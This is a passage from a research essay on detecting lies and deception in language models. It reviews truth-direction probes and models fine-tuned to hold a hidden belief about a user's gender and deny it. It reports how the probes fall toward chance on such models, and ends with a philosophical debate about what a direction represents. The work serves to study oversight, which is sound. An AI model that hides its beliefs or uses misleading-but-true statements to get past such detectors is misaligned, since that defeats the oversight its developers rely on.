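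These results are better evidence that a direction tracks truth than that it tracks belief. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so default belief and truth never differed. They also count a persona's falsehoods as lies because users see the same false content whatever the model's reasons, though they grant that such answers are not clear examples of deception. Williams and colleagues describe the usual definition of lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, under which an actor who says the earth is flat isn't lying.

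### Models trained to lie

A model trained to say false things isn't necessarily lying. If developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it might come to believe this, or it might only learn to produce the words automatically. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raised this problem for earlier tests. Cooney and colleagues later examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposed to be hiding.

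They therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type believes that every user is a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée", but if the user asks, it says it doesn't know their gender. Other models were trained to assume that the user is a man. In new situations where gender mattered only implicitly, the models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with another. Since the assumption doesn't depend on who the user is, it can be false, unlike the beliefs in the persona experiments.

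The probes did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe, the median fell from 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for to 0.52 on lies the models had been trained to tell (chance is 0.5). Part of this drop came from a badly placed threshold, since the probe's AUC was still 0.75. Did-You-Lie fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had been trained afresh for each model, so the drops didn't come from using a probe trained on an earlier version of the model.

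Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, made a model hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning seems to have changed whatever this probe detects. The best detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. Its score was partly due to how Cooney and colleagues had verified the hidden beliefs, which was by keeping only responses whose reasoning clearly showed them.

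Researchers acknowledge a circularity in work on detecting lies. To show that a model is lying, they must first establish what it believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method can expose, and these may not include the lies that matter most.

### From lying to deceiving

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, which a speaker can do without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some language models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe that correctly classified each of these statements as true would not detect the deception.

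Deception requires an intention, and a truth direction provides no evidence of one. We would need to show that the model chose its words because of what they would lead the listener to believe. One test would be to tell the model that the listener already knows the answer. A model that was trying to mislead should then have less reason to state the falsehood, whereas one that had learned a reflex should keep stating it.

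### How much has to be true

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they respond to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying in particular. The stronger is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal *G*" with at least 95% confidence. A probe might fulfil the weaker hope but fall far short of the stronger one, so it matters what we mean when we say that a direction represents truth.

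A realist holds that the claim is correct only if the direction has that content, whether or not saying so is helpful. Theories of content disagree about what gives it that content, but most treat this as something to discover. A pragmatist holds that the claim is warranted if it explains enough. Lampinen and colleagues take one such standard from the philosopher Rosa Cao, on which a pattern of activity counts as a representation insofar as we can reliably decode the expected information from it and changing it alters behaviour in the expected way.

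This standard is stricter than it sounds. A direction labeled "truth" fails it if the direction ranks "[11]" above "(13)", because the label predicts the opposite ranking. A realist and a pragmatist would ask for much the same experiments to support the stronger hope, since both need the claim to hold in untested situations.

Pragmatists and realists disagree when experiments can't decide between two descriptions of what a direction represents. Suppose *true* and *generally accepted* explain a direction's behaviour equally well in every case we care about. A pragmatist can use whichever description suits the purpose, while a realist will think there may be a further fact that settles which is correct, perhaps in the model's training history. Herrmann and Levinstein take a partly pragmatic view, because they want a belief-like representation to be useful to the people interpreting the model.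 On this view, whether a representation is uniform depends on the methods available, so a model whose truth directions look scattered today could count as having a uniform representation once researchers knew where to look, even if its weights hadn't changed. A realist would say that researchers had learned more about the model but its representation was the same as before.

The pragmatist's answer seems least satisfying for lying. Someone misled by a chatbot may want to know whether it lied, and "it is useful to describe it that way" sounds like an evasion. A pragmatist could reply that the description is useful only if it predicts what the chatbot would have said if its beliefs or the listener's had been different, and that the investigator doesn't decide whether those predictions are correct.

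### Vehicles without content

Egan is a realist about vehicles and the computations they perform, and a pragmatist about content. On her view, a direction in a model's activations and its effects are real, but "truth" is our gloss on the direction.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists can't identify the vehicles without the gloss. Neuroscientists look for activity that correlates with an experimental variable, provisionally treat that variable as its content, and revise both the vehicle and the content as they learn more. They may start with the firing rate of single cells and end with the timing of activity across a whole population. Mace and Roskies argue that if the choice of vehicle depends on content throughout this process, the theory can't include vehicles but exclude content.

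The probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared were all linear and differed mainly in what their designers used as examples of truth, honesty or deception. Different examples produced different directions, so someone who thinks the relevant content is honesty will pick out a different direction from someone who thinks it is truth.

The best reply is that this concerns how researchers find a vehicle, not what makes it one. A person might find a key by looking for something that opens a particular door, but the key would have the same shape if nobody had looked. Once researchers have a direction, they can record its entries, ablate it and measure the effect on later layers without mentioning truth. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms like these. They still think that excluding a practice so central to building the theory from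 the theory itself would be a verbal manoeuvre.

For networks, the reply defends the direction's existence and effects well, since every activation can be measured. It explains less well why this direction, among all those that affect the output, should count as a vehicle. SAEs can produce candidates without labels, but the candidates change with dictionary size. A defender of Egan could choose the directions that best describe the computation, as her theory suggests, but would then need a standard for the best description that doesn't depend on what the computation is about. Mace and Roskies suspect that her position will collapse into either pragmatism about vehicles as well as content, or realism about content.
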